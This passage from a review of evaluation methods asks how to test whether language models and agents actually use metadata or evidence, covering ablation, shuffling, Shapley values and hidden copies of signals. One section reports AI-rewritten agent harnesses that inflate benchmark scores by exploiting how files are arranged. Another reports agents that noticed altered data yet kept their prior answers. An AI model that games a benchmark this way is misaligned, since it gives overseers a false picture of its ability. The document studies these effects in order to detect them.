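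The models don't seem to follow a simple rule such as "take the version collected first" or "take the nearest date". When one collection date matched the question's date and the other was a day earlier, assigning the matching date to the older version still lowered accuracy by 29.0 to 39.6 points, even though that version now had the later collection date. But when both dates were months after the question's date, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points. A collection date seems to matter mainly when it is the same as the question's date or close to it.

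Stronger models did much better. The swap lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and none of these losses was clearly different from zero. Both models reason before they answer, which may partly explain this, since turning on reasoning in Qwen3.5-35B cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But reasoning does not always prevent a large loss, as Nemotron-3-Nano, another reasoning model, lost 51.8 points.

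### Using one field in place of better evidence

Even an informative field can do harm if the model relies on it when another field is more relevant. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) studied systems that retrieve facts for a language model and attach metadata to them. The metadata could include the dates between which a fact was valid, a confidence score, notes on conflicting sources and details of the fact's origin.

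One of their benchmarks, TempLAMA, asks questions whose answers change over time, such as which team the American football player Peyton Manning played for in 2012. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Adding validity dates raised the score by 0.220 compared with records whose metadata fields were blank. Adding confidence scores and conflict notes changed it by −0.005, and adding details of origin changed it by −0.011. Neither change is clearly different from zero.

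Zerhoudi and colleagues then instructed GPT-4.1-mini to use the metadata. The share of responses that cited confidence scores rose from 14% to 70%, but the model's score fell by 0.192 on TempLAMA and by 0.032 on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. In the Manning question, one record placed him with the Indianapolis Colts from 2010, with a confidence of 0.9, and another placed him with the Denver Broncos from 2012, with a lower confidence. The model chose the Colts. If the confidence scores caused this choice, swapping them would have changed the answer, and a replacement test would have correctly shown that the model used them.

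Zerhoudi and colleagues hypothesize that fields compete for a model's attention and that the field that is easiest to process gets it. Two of their results fit this poorly. The share of responses that cited dates stayed at 50% after the instruction rather than falling. Reversing all the confidence scores also had no effect on accuracy across 3,000 questions, which is surprising if models choose facts by their scores. The results are compatible if the reversal used the ordinary prompt, under which few responses cited the scores. Otherwise, the instruction may have done harm in some way that doesn't depend on the scores' values. Reversing the scores with the instruction in place, and counting changed answers as well as measuring accuracy, would help to settle this.

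### Telling a shortcut from unfamiliar or harder input

When accuracy falls after a replacement, the model may have lost a shortcut, or the new input may be harder to handle. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with AI agents in *Bad Genius*. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that controls its searches, tools and memory. Developers can have another AI rewrite the harness to raise a benchmark score, and the new harness may exploit how the benchmark arranges its files.

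The Syn-Ledger benchmark has 320 arithmetic tasks, each with twelve documents, two of which contain the necessary amounts. Five features could make a document easier to find or read: a short filename, a shallow folder, an early place in the search results, relevant records near the top, and a plain table format. In the original version, seven eighths of the necessary documents had the favourable form of each feature. In a balanced version, the features could not be used to tell which documents were needed, while the questions, amounts and answers stayed the same.

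| Harness | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, balanced (%) | Gain over initial harness, original (points) | Gain, balanced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 | +5.3 | +23.1 |

HarnessEvolve is an existing method for rewriting harnesses. CHASE, Zhu and colleagues' own method, searches for harmless changes to the benchmark that wipe out a new harness's gains, then requires later versions of the harness to withstand them. The scores come from 208 tasks that neither method had used for rewriting. Testing on new tasks is the usual protection against overfitting, but it didn't expose the problem here because the new tasks in the benchmark's original version had the same helpful arrangement of files.

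The initial harness lost 67 points, although nobody had tuned it to this benchmark. Some of that loss may reflect a tendency to rely on the first search results. But the balanced version is also harder for an agent that ignores the five features. The agent can open files only six times per task and sees three of a document's six records each time, so reaching evidence further down takes more of those six opens. Comparing each harness's gain over the initial one removes much of this shared difficulty. HarnessEvolve's gain shrank by 8.7 points (95% CI 2.4 to 14.9), and the remaining 3.0 points could be due to chance.

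Zhu and colleagues also found that irrelevant metadata can reduce a gain. In a test with company reports, they added a field to every search result that stated a boundary offset of −10 lines. They left the text unchanged, so all of the evidence was still there. The tuned harness's gain fell by 9.8 points, though the test used only 15 new questions, with ten runs each.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, offer a more formal way to distinguish a shortcut from ordinary domain shift in systems that detect fake speech. A feature counts as a shortcut only if it is associated with the label in the training data solely because of how people produced that data, and if the model's internal representation encodes it in addition to the genuine traces of speech synthesis. In one widely used dataset, silence meets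 the first condition, because real and fake recordings have different amounts of it. Ordinary domain shift is a change unrelated to whether the speech is real, such as phone-line compression, and it can make any model worse.

The test alters the suspected feature without touching the genuine evidence, and compares models that could learn the shortcut with models that could not. Rubio and colleagues measured the relative rise in detection cost, which combines missed fakes and false alarms:

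relative rise = (cost after the change − cost before) / cost before

One model was trained on recordings with the silence intact, and another on recordings that a program had altered in several ways, including by cutting out silence.

| Change to the test recordings | Relative rise, silence intact in training | Relative rise, silence often cut in training | Rubio and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
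| Four seconds of silence added at the start | +63.07 | −0.11 | Shortcut |
| Compression for phone and internet calls | +0.81 | +0.68 | Domain shift |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed | +32.99 | +8.03 | Loss of genuine evidence |

Added silence raised the first model's cost from 0.004 to about 0.26. This increase of more than sixtyfold looks so large partly because the starting cost was so low. The second model's cost fell from 0.20 to about 0.18. The two costs still changed in opposite directions, so the evidence for a shortcut holds. But the second model, which did not depend on silence, performed much worse on the unaltered recordings, where its cost was about 50 times as high as the first's.

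A difference in damage between models is stronger evidence of a shortcut than similar damage is of domain shift, because models that had all learned the same shortcut would fail together. The low frequencies might contain both genuine evidence and a shortcut shared by all the models, and the comparison couldn't reveal that shortcut. To detect it, the comparison must include at least one model trained on data in which the suspected feature didn't predict the answer.

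An experimenter could use the same design for the policy questions by fine-tuning two copies of a model. The newest version would be right 90% of the time in the first copy's training data and half the time in the second's. If only the first copy fails on the conflict items, it has probably learned to pick the newest version. If both do equally badly when the dates appear in an unusual format, the format is the more likely cause.

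## Why no change does not prove the signal is ignored

If an experimenter blanks the fridge temperatures in the vaccine test and the model's answers stay the same, the model may be ignoring the temperature. It may also have found the same reading elsewhere in the prompt, or the test may contain no batch whose temperature matters. More items and an equivalence test would help rule out a small effect, but they would not reveal a second copy of the temperature in the delivery notes.

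### Weak models and skewed answers

In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Kan Shao audits benchmarks in which a model has to judge a question or claim against some evidence. Here the evidence is the supplied signal, and metadata such as the type of question is a possible shortcut. The audit uses two statistics:

metadata-predictability ratio = accuracy from metadata alone / accuracy of the full system

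evidence-shuffling drop = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence

The ratio's numerator comes from a predictor that uses only the metadata and gives the most common answer for each kind of item. A ratio near 1 means that this predictor does about as well as the full system. The evidence-shuffling drop is the drop in performance from shuffling evidence passages instead of metadata, averaged over eight shuffles.

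Shao measured the drop on three existing benchmarks, using a simple word-based classifier and four small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. In FEVER, it checks claims against Wikipedia, and in HotpotQA, it answers questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages.

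| Benchmark | Simple classifier | BERT | DistilBERT | ELECTRA-small | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, reconstructed | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | not reported |

The simple classifier can't show whether the premises in SNLI matter, because it only adds up a weight for each word and can't compare the premise with the hypothesis. Without that comparison, a premise is useless. SciBERT scored 0.34 when it saw only the premise, about the same as guessing among three answers, and 0.60 when it saw only the hypothesis. The zero effect is probably correct for the classifier, but it is wrong for the benchmark and for stronger models. An experimenter who tests a small model to save money therefore can't assume that a larger one ignores the same field.

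The zeros for HotpotQA have a different cause. Shao reconstructed the labels with a rule based on the question type, the answer type and the number of supporting facts, and the rule gave 578 of the 600 test items the same label. A model that always gives that label is right 96.3% of the time, and no shuffle can change its score. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 97.5%, which is seven more correct items.

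Even a model that read the evidence perfectly would have dropped by at most about 7 points. If the label depended on the evidence alone, a randomly chosen passage would still point to the item's own label in 0.963² + 0.037² = 92.9% of cases. Shao therefore treats the result as a warning about the benchmark, not as proof that the evidence is irrelevant.

The audit also includes an artificial version of HotpotQA, which Shao built to combine a moderate ratio (0.643) with a drop of exactly zero. That ratio might reassure someone who checked only whether metadata predicts the answers, even though the evidence had no effect. The dataset proves that a metadata check can miss the problem, but Shao found no natural benchmark with the same combination, so the audit doesn't show that this happens in practice.

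The ratio is also hard to interpret by itself because it doesn't account for how common the most common answer is. Subtracting that answer's share from both accuracies lowers the ratio for the artificial dataset from 0.643 to 0.03, so the metadata hardly helped. Shao recommends reporting both statistics and, when the drop is near zero, repeating the test with stronger models and with parts of the input removed.

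A test set can also lack cases where a field matters. If every fridge in the vaccine test was between 3 and 7 °C, shuffling the temperatures would never change the right answer. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes the same problem in checklists that language models use to grade other models' work. If none of the graded examples contains a particular flaw, the check for that flaw gets zero credit, even if it is necessary.

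### Two copies of the same fact

Suppose that each vaccine prompt has the line "Fridge temperature: 11 °C" and, further down, a logger summary with the line "Highest reading: 11 °C". A model answers 90% of the questions correctly if it has at least one of these lines, and 50% if it has neither. Blanking either line alone leaves its accuracy at 90%. An experimenter who ran only those two tests would conclude that the model ignores both lines, but blanking them together lowers accuracy by 40 points.

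Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens when models answer questions about long documents. Benchmarks usually record one place where the answer appears, such as a chart, but the answer may also be in the text or a summary. Yuan and colleagues gave each model six pages that included at least one such copy. They kept the questions the model answered correctly, then covered either the recorded place or every copy they knew of.

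| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, recorded place covered | Still correct, all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the recorded place was covered but became wrong when all the copies were covered. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain the difference. The samples are small, and every input contained a copy by design, so these figures don't show how often a test goes wrong on ordinary documents. In a sample from one benchmark, Yuan and colleagues found a copy outside the recorded place for 19.5% of the questions, and human reviewers' corrections suggest that the true share is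 closer to a third.

Covering one place where a fact appears shows whether the model needs that place, while covering all of them shows whether its answer depends on the fact. If two places give the same fact, neither test can show which one the model used. Changing one copy to a different value would show which copy the model uses when they conflict, but the model might not rely on the same copy when they agree.

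Correlated inputs can hide each other's effects even when they aren't exact copies. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a random forest that classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy. Shuffling any one measurement lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 points, although the forest must be using some of them. The tutorial suggests grouping correlated measurements, keeping one from each group and training a new forest, which is also 97% accurate. But the new forest is a different model, so an experimenter who wants to know what the original uses can shuffle each group as a block instead.

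Something similar may have happened with metadata in a search system. In *SRAG*, Shah, Ryali and Venkatesh (2026) built a system that retrieves passages to answer questions about company finances. They added five kinds of metadata to both questions and passages: semantic tags, topics, the type of question or passage, sentiment, and short factual statements. The average grade from a GPT-5 judge rose from 72.4 to 94.4 out of 100 (p = 2 × 10⁻¹³).

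Removing one kind of metadata at a time changed the grade by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and none of the five changes was significant. Together they added up to −1.3 points, while providing all the metadata raised the grade by 22 points. In the wound-care study, by contrast, the changes from removing single fields added up to roughly that study's whole gain from metadata.

Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between the fields, and the spread of the grades is consistent with that. The metadata raised the grade on 44% of questions, by an average of 52 points, and lowered it on 41%, by an average of 2. The gain therefore came from large improvements on a minority of questions, where perhaps any of several fields was enough to retrieve the passage that the plain system had missed. But Shah and colleagues never removed two fields at once or tried metadata from other passages.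 If the system improved simply because every passage now began with a block of extra text, removing single fields would give much the same results.

### Fields that only work together

Some fields are useful only in combination with another field. Suppose that half of the temperature readings in a test are 5 and half are 40, and that each value comes equally often from Celsius and Fahrenheit loggers. A batch is usable only if its reading is 5°C or 40°F. Neither the reading nor the unit alone helps predict whether a batch is usable.

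An experimenter who starts with neither field and tests adding each one alone will see no improvement from either. This is the reverse of the problem with duplicates. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Fields in the prompt | Two copies of the temperature | Reading and unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Only one of the two | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

Removing one field at a time misses the duplicates, and adding one field at a time misses the reading and unit. Running all four combinations catches both problems. If A is the accuracy with a given set of fields, then

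interaction = A(both) − A(first only) − A(second only) + A(neither)

The interaction is −40 points for the duplicates and +40 points for the reading and unit. It is zero if each field adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses a related measure from information theory to distinguish search systems that find the same information from those that complement each other.

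### Joint ablation and Shapley values

Joint ablation means removing several fields in the same run. With ten fields, removing each field and each pair separately takes 55 altered runs of the test set. This finds a fact that appears in two fields, but not one that appears in three, because removing any two leaves a copy. It takes fewer runs to start by removing all the fields and, if accuracy falls, to split them into groups and remove one group at a time. If accuracy doesn't change when all ten are gone, the fields have no net benefit on these items, although some may help while others do harm.

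Joint ablation also matters to a developer who wants to shorten a prompt. In an example from *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, either of two checks in a grading checklist is safe to delete, but deleting both leaves a flaw that only one other check can catch. A developer who deletes at once every field that showed no drop when ablated alone could lose all the benefit those fields provided, so it is safer to delete one and test the rest again.

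Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total gain among the fields. Imagine adding the fields to the prompt one by one in a random order. A field's Shapley value is the improvement in accuracy when it goes in, averaged over all possible orders. For k fields, the formula, as written in *Additive Models Explained* (2025) for features in general, is

φ_i = Σ ( |S|! · (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ) · ( A(S with i) − A(S) )

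The sum runs over every set S of fields that doesn't include field i, |S| is the number of fields in the set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those fields come before i. In the table above, a copy of the temperature adds 40 points if it goes in first and nothing if it goes in second, so each copy's value is 20 points and the two together get the full 40.

This avoids the false zero, but it doesn't show which fields are duplicates. The reading adds nothing if it goes in before the unit and 40 points if after, so its value also averages 20. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for whole models, where two identical models each get positive credit although a system with one doesn't need the other.

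Each copy also gets less credit as the number of copies grows. With ten copies of the temperature, each would get 4 points, and an experimenter who ignores values below 5 would discard all of them. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports this effect in a malware detector. When each feature the detector used had one exact copy, the original features lost about half their credit, although the detector's predictions did not change. Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method, which estimates each text block's effect from 128 random deletions. When a fact had copies, the recorded block got about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together got about as much as a single block normally does.

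The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the accuracy for every possible set of fields, so k fields require 2^k runs of the test set, which is 32 runs for five fields and 1,024 for ten. With 1,000 items, ten fields would take about a million model calls. Shah and colleagues had only five fields, but they judged that the exact calculation would take too much computation because they would have had to repeat the retrieval, the answers and the grading for each combination.

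Experimenters can reduce the computation by sampling some of the orders or by treating similar inputs as one. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) groups similar documents in this way. For a prompt with a few suspected duplicates, though, testing the four combinations in the table gives a clearer answer than Shapley values and takes only four runs.

### Signals that survive the edit

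The copies so far were in fields or passages that an experimenter could find by reading the prompt. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had to deal with hidden copies. They tested AI agents that answer biology questions by writing code to analyse data files. For each question, they made versions of the data with the evidence intact, removed or reversed. In one question, the agent had to name the gene that marks a certain type of cell, and the right answer was PECAM1. In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, in every cell, so that the data pointed to PAX7.

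During development, one agent used a file name stored in a compressed file's header to work out that a swap had taken place. The data files also came with precomputed summaries that still reflected the original evidence. An agent that relied on either could have kept its old answer after the swap, and the test would have shown no change.

Zhang and Li fixed this by passing every file, including the originals, through a single program that removed the summaries and wrote uniform headers. They applied each edit to every copy of the measurements in a file, then used a statistic they had chosen in advance to recalculate which answer the edited data supported.

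Clean files don't help if the model can answer correctly without them. On ten questions about genes, Claude models were 87% accurate without any data, and agents built on them followed the reversed evidence in only 58% of runs. Some agents detected that something was wrong but still gave the old answer. Zhang and Li then replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the questions. Accuracy without data fell to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data hardly changed. After this change, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs.

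The agents could analyse the data all along, so their failure to follow it is weak evidence about their ability. Their knowledge of the genes probably competed with the data, although removing the names may also have removed other clues.

A model can also infer a deleted value from other details, as with the power cut in the delivery notes. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) gives the example of a call in which the chip company AMD presented its results to investors. Many language models can still identify AMD after the names of the company and its executives are removed, because the text mentions a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Blanking a company-name field would have little effect on such a model, even if it relied heavily on knowing the company.

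Photographs carry traces of their own metadata. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders, networks that turn pictures into embeddings, by training simple classifiers to predict camera and processing settings from the embeddings. For some encoders, the classifiers identified the level of compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 17% to 33%. With 95% of each image covered to hide its subject, classifiers for some encoders still identified the camera maker, out of nine, with over 30% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

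Ramos and colleagues also tested whether these traces affect image search. They photographed 730 scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, and used one photo of each pair to search for the other. When the other photos in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query, one encoder's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. An experimenter who blanks a "camera" field beside an image therefore removes only one copy of the signal, and the other remains in the image itself.

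In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that traces of camera settings help a network guess the subject of an image, because settings and subjects are correlated in large collections of training images. For example, photos of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. To test this, they compressed training images and varied how often the compression settings matched the subject. The more often they matched, the more the settings interfered with the network's recognition of objects. If this holds for other kinds of metadata, hidden copies are most likely to matter for the fields most closely tied to the content in training, which are often the ones an experimenter wants to test.

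### Checking a null result

The first check is to search the input for copies, but an automatic search misses some copies and flags unrelated text. When Yuan and colleagues searched for the key words and numbers of a fact, they found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages they flagged had one, because a figure such as "41%" can refer to many things. Asking a model to confirm each match raised the share of correct matches to 68%, but the search then found only 55% of the copies. The simple search is safer for ruling out hidden copies, but deleting its matches removes more unrelated text, so it is important to delete a similar amount of random text as a comparison.

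Searching the edited input for the original value won't find a signal that is in pixels or that a model can infer from other details. The experimenter can instead try to recover the value from the edited input. With text, they could ask a strong language model to guess the deleted company or date. With images or numbers, they could train a classifier, as Ramos and colleagues did, or recalculate a statistic, as Zhang and Li did. If the guesses are clearly better than always choosing the most common value, the edit has left part of the signal in place. Poor guesses are weaker evidence, because the recovery method may not be good enough.

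The experimenter should also include a positive control, a case in which a working test is certain to find a change. For the vaccine test, one control is to ask the model to repeat the fridge temperature before and after the edit. If the answer stays the same, the edit probably didn't reach the model. Another is to give the model only a temperature and the storage rule, then change the temperature from 5 to 25 °C. If the model repeats the new temperature correctly but doesn't change its decision, it may be too weak for the task, or the software that records its answers may be faulty.

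FEVER was the positive control in Shao's audit. After the shuffle, a model declined to judge at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, which is a sensible response to unrelated evidence. This shows that the procedure could detect the use of evidence, so the zeros for HotpotQA did not come from a test that always returns zero.

Controls can also reveal copies of a fact that a search missed. Yuan and colleagues included facts that their search had found in only one place, and required that no more than 20% of the correct answers stay correct when they covered that place. GPT-6.1 Sol exceeded this limit, with 19 answers (28%) staying correct. In 14 of those cases, the fact was still somewhere in the input.

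A test that passes an easy control may still miss subtler use of the signal. A model may react to a change from 5 to 25 °C but not to one from 7 to 9 °C, even though both cross the limit for safe storage. Adding a few controls with smaller changes like the second shows how large a temperature change must be before the model responds.
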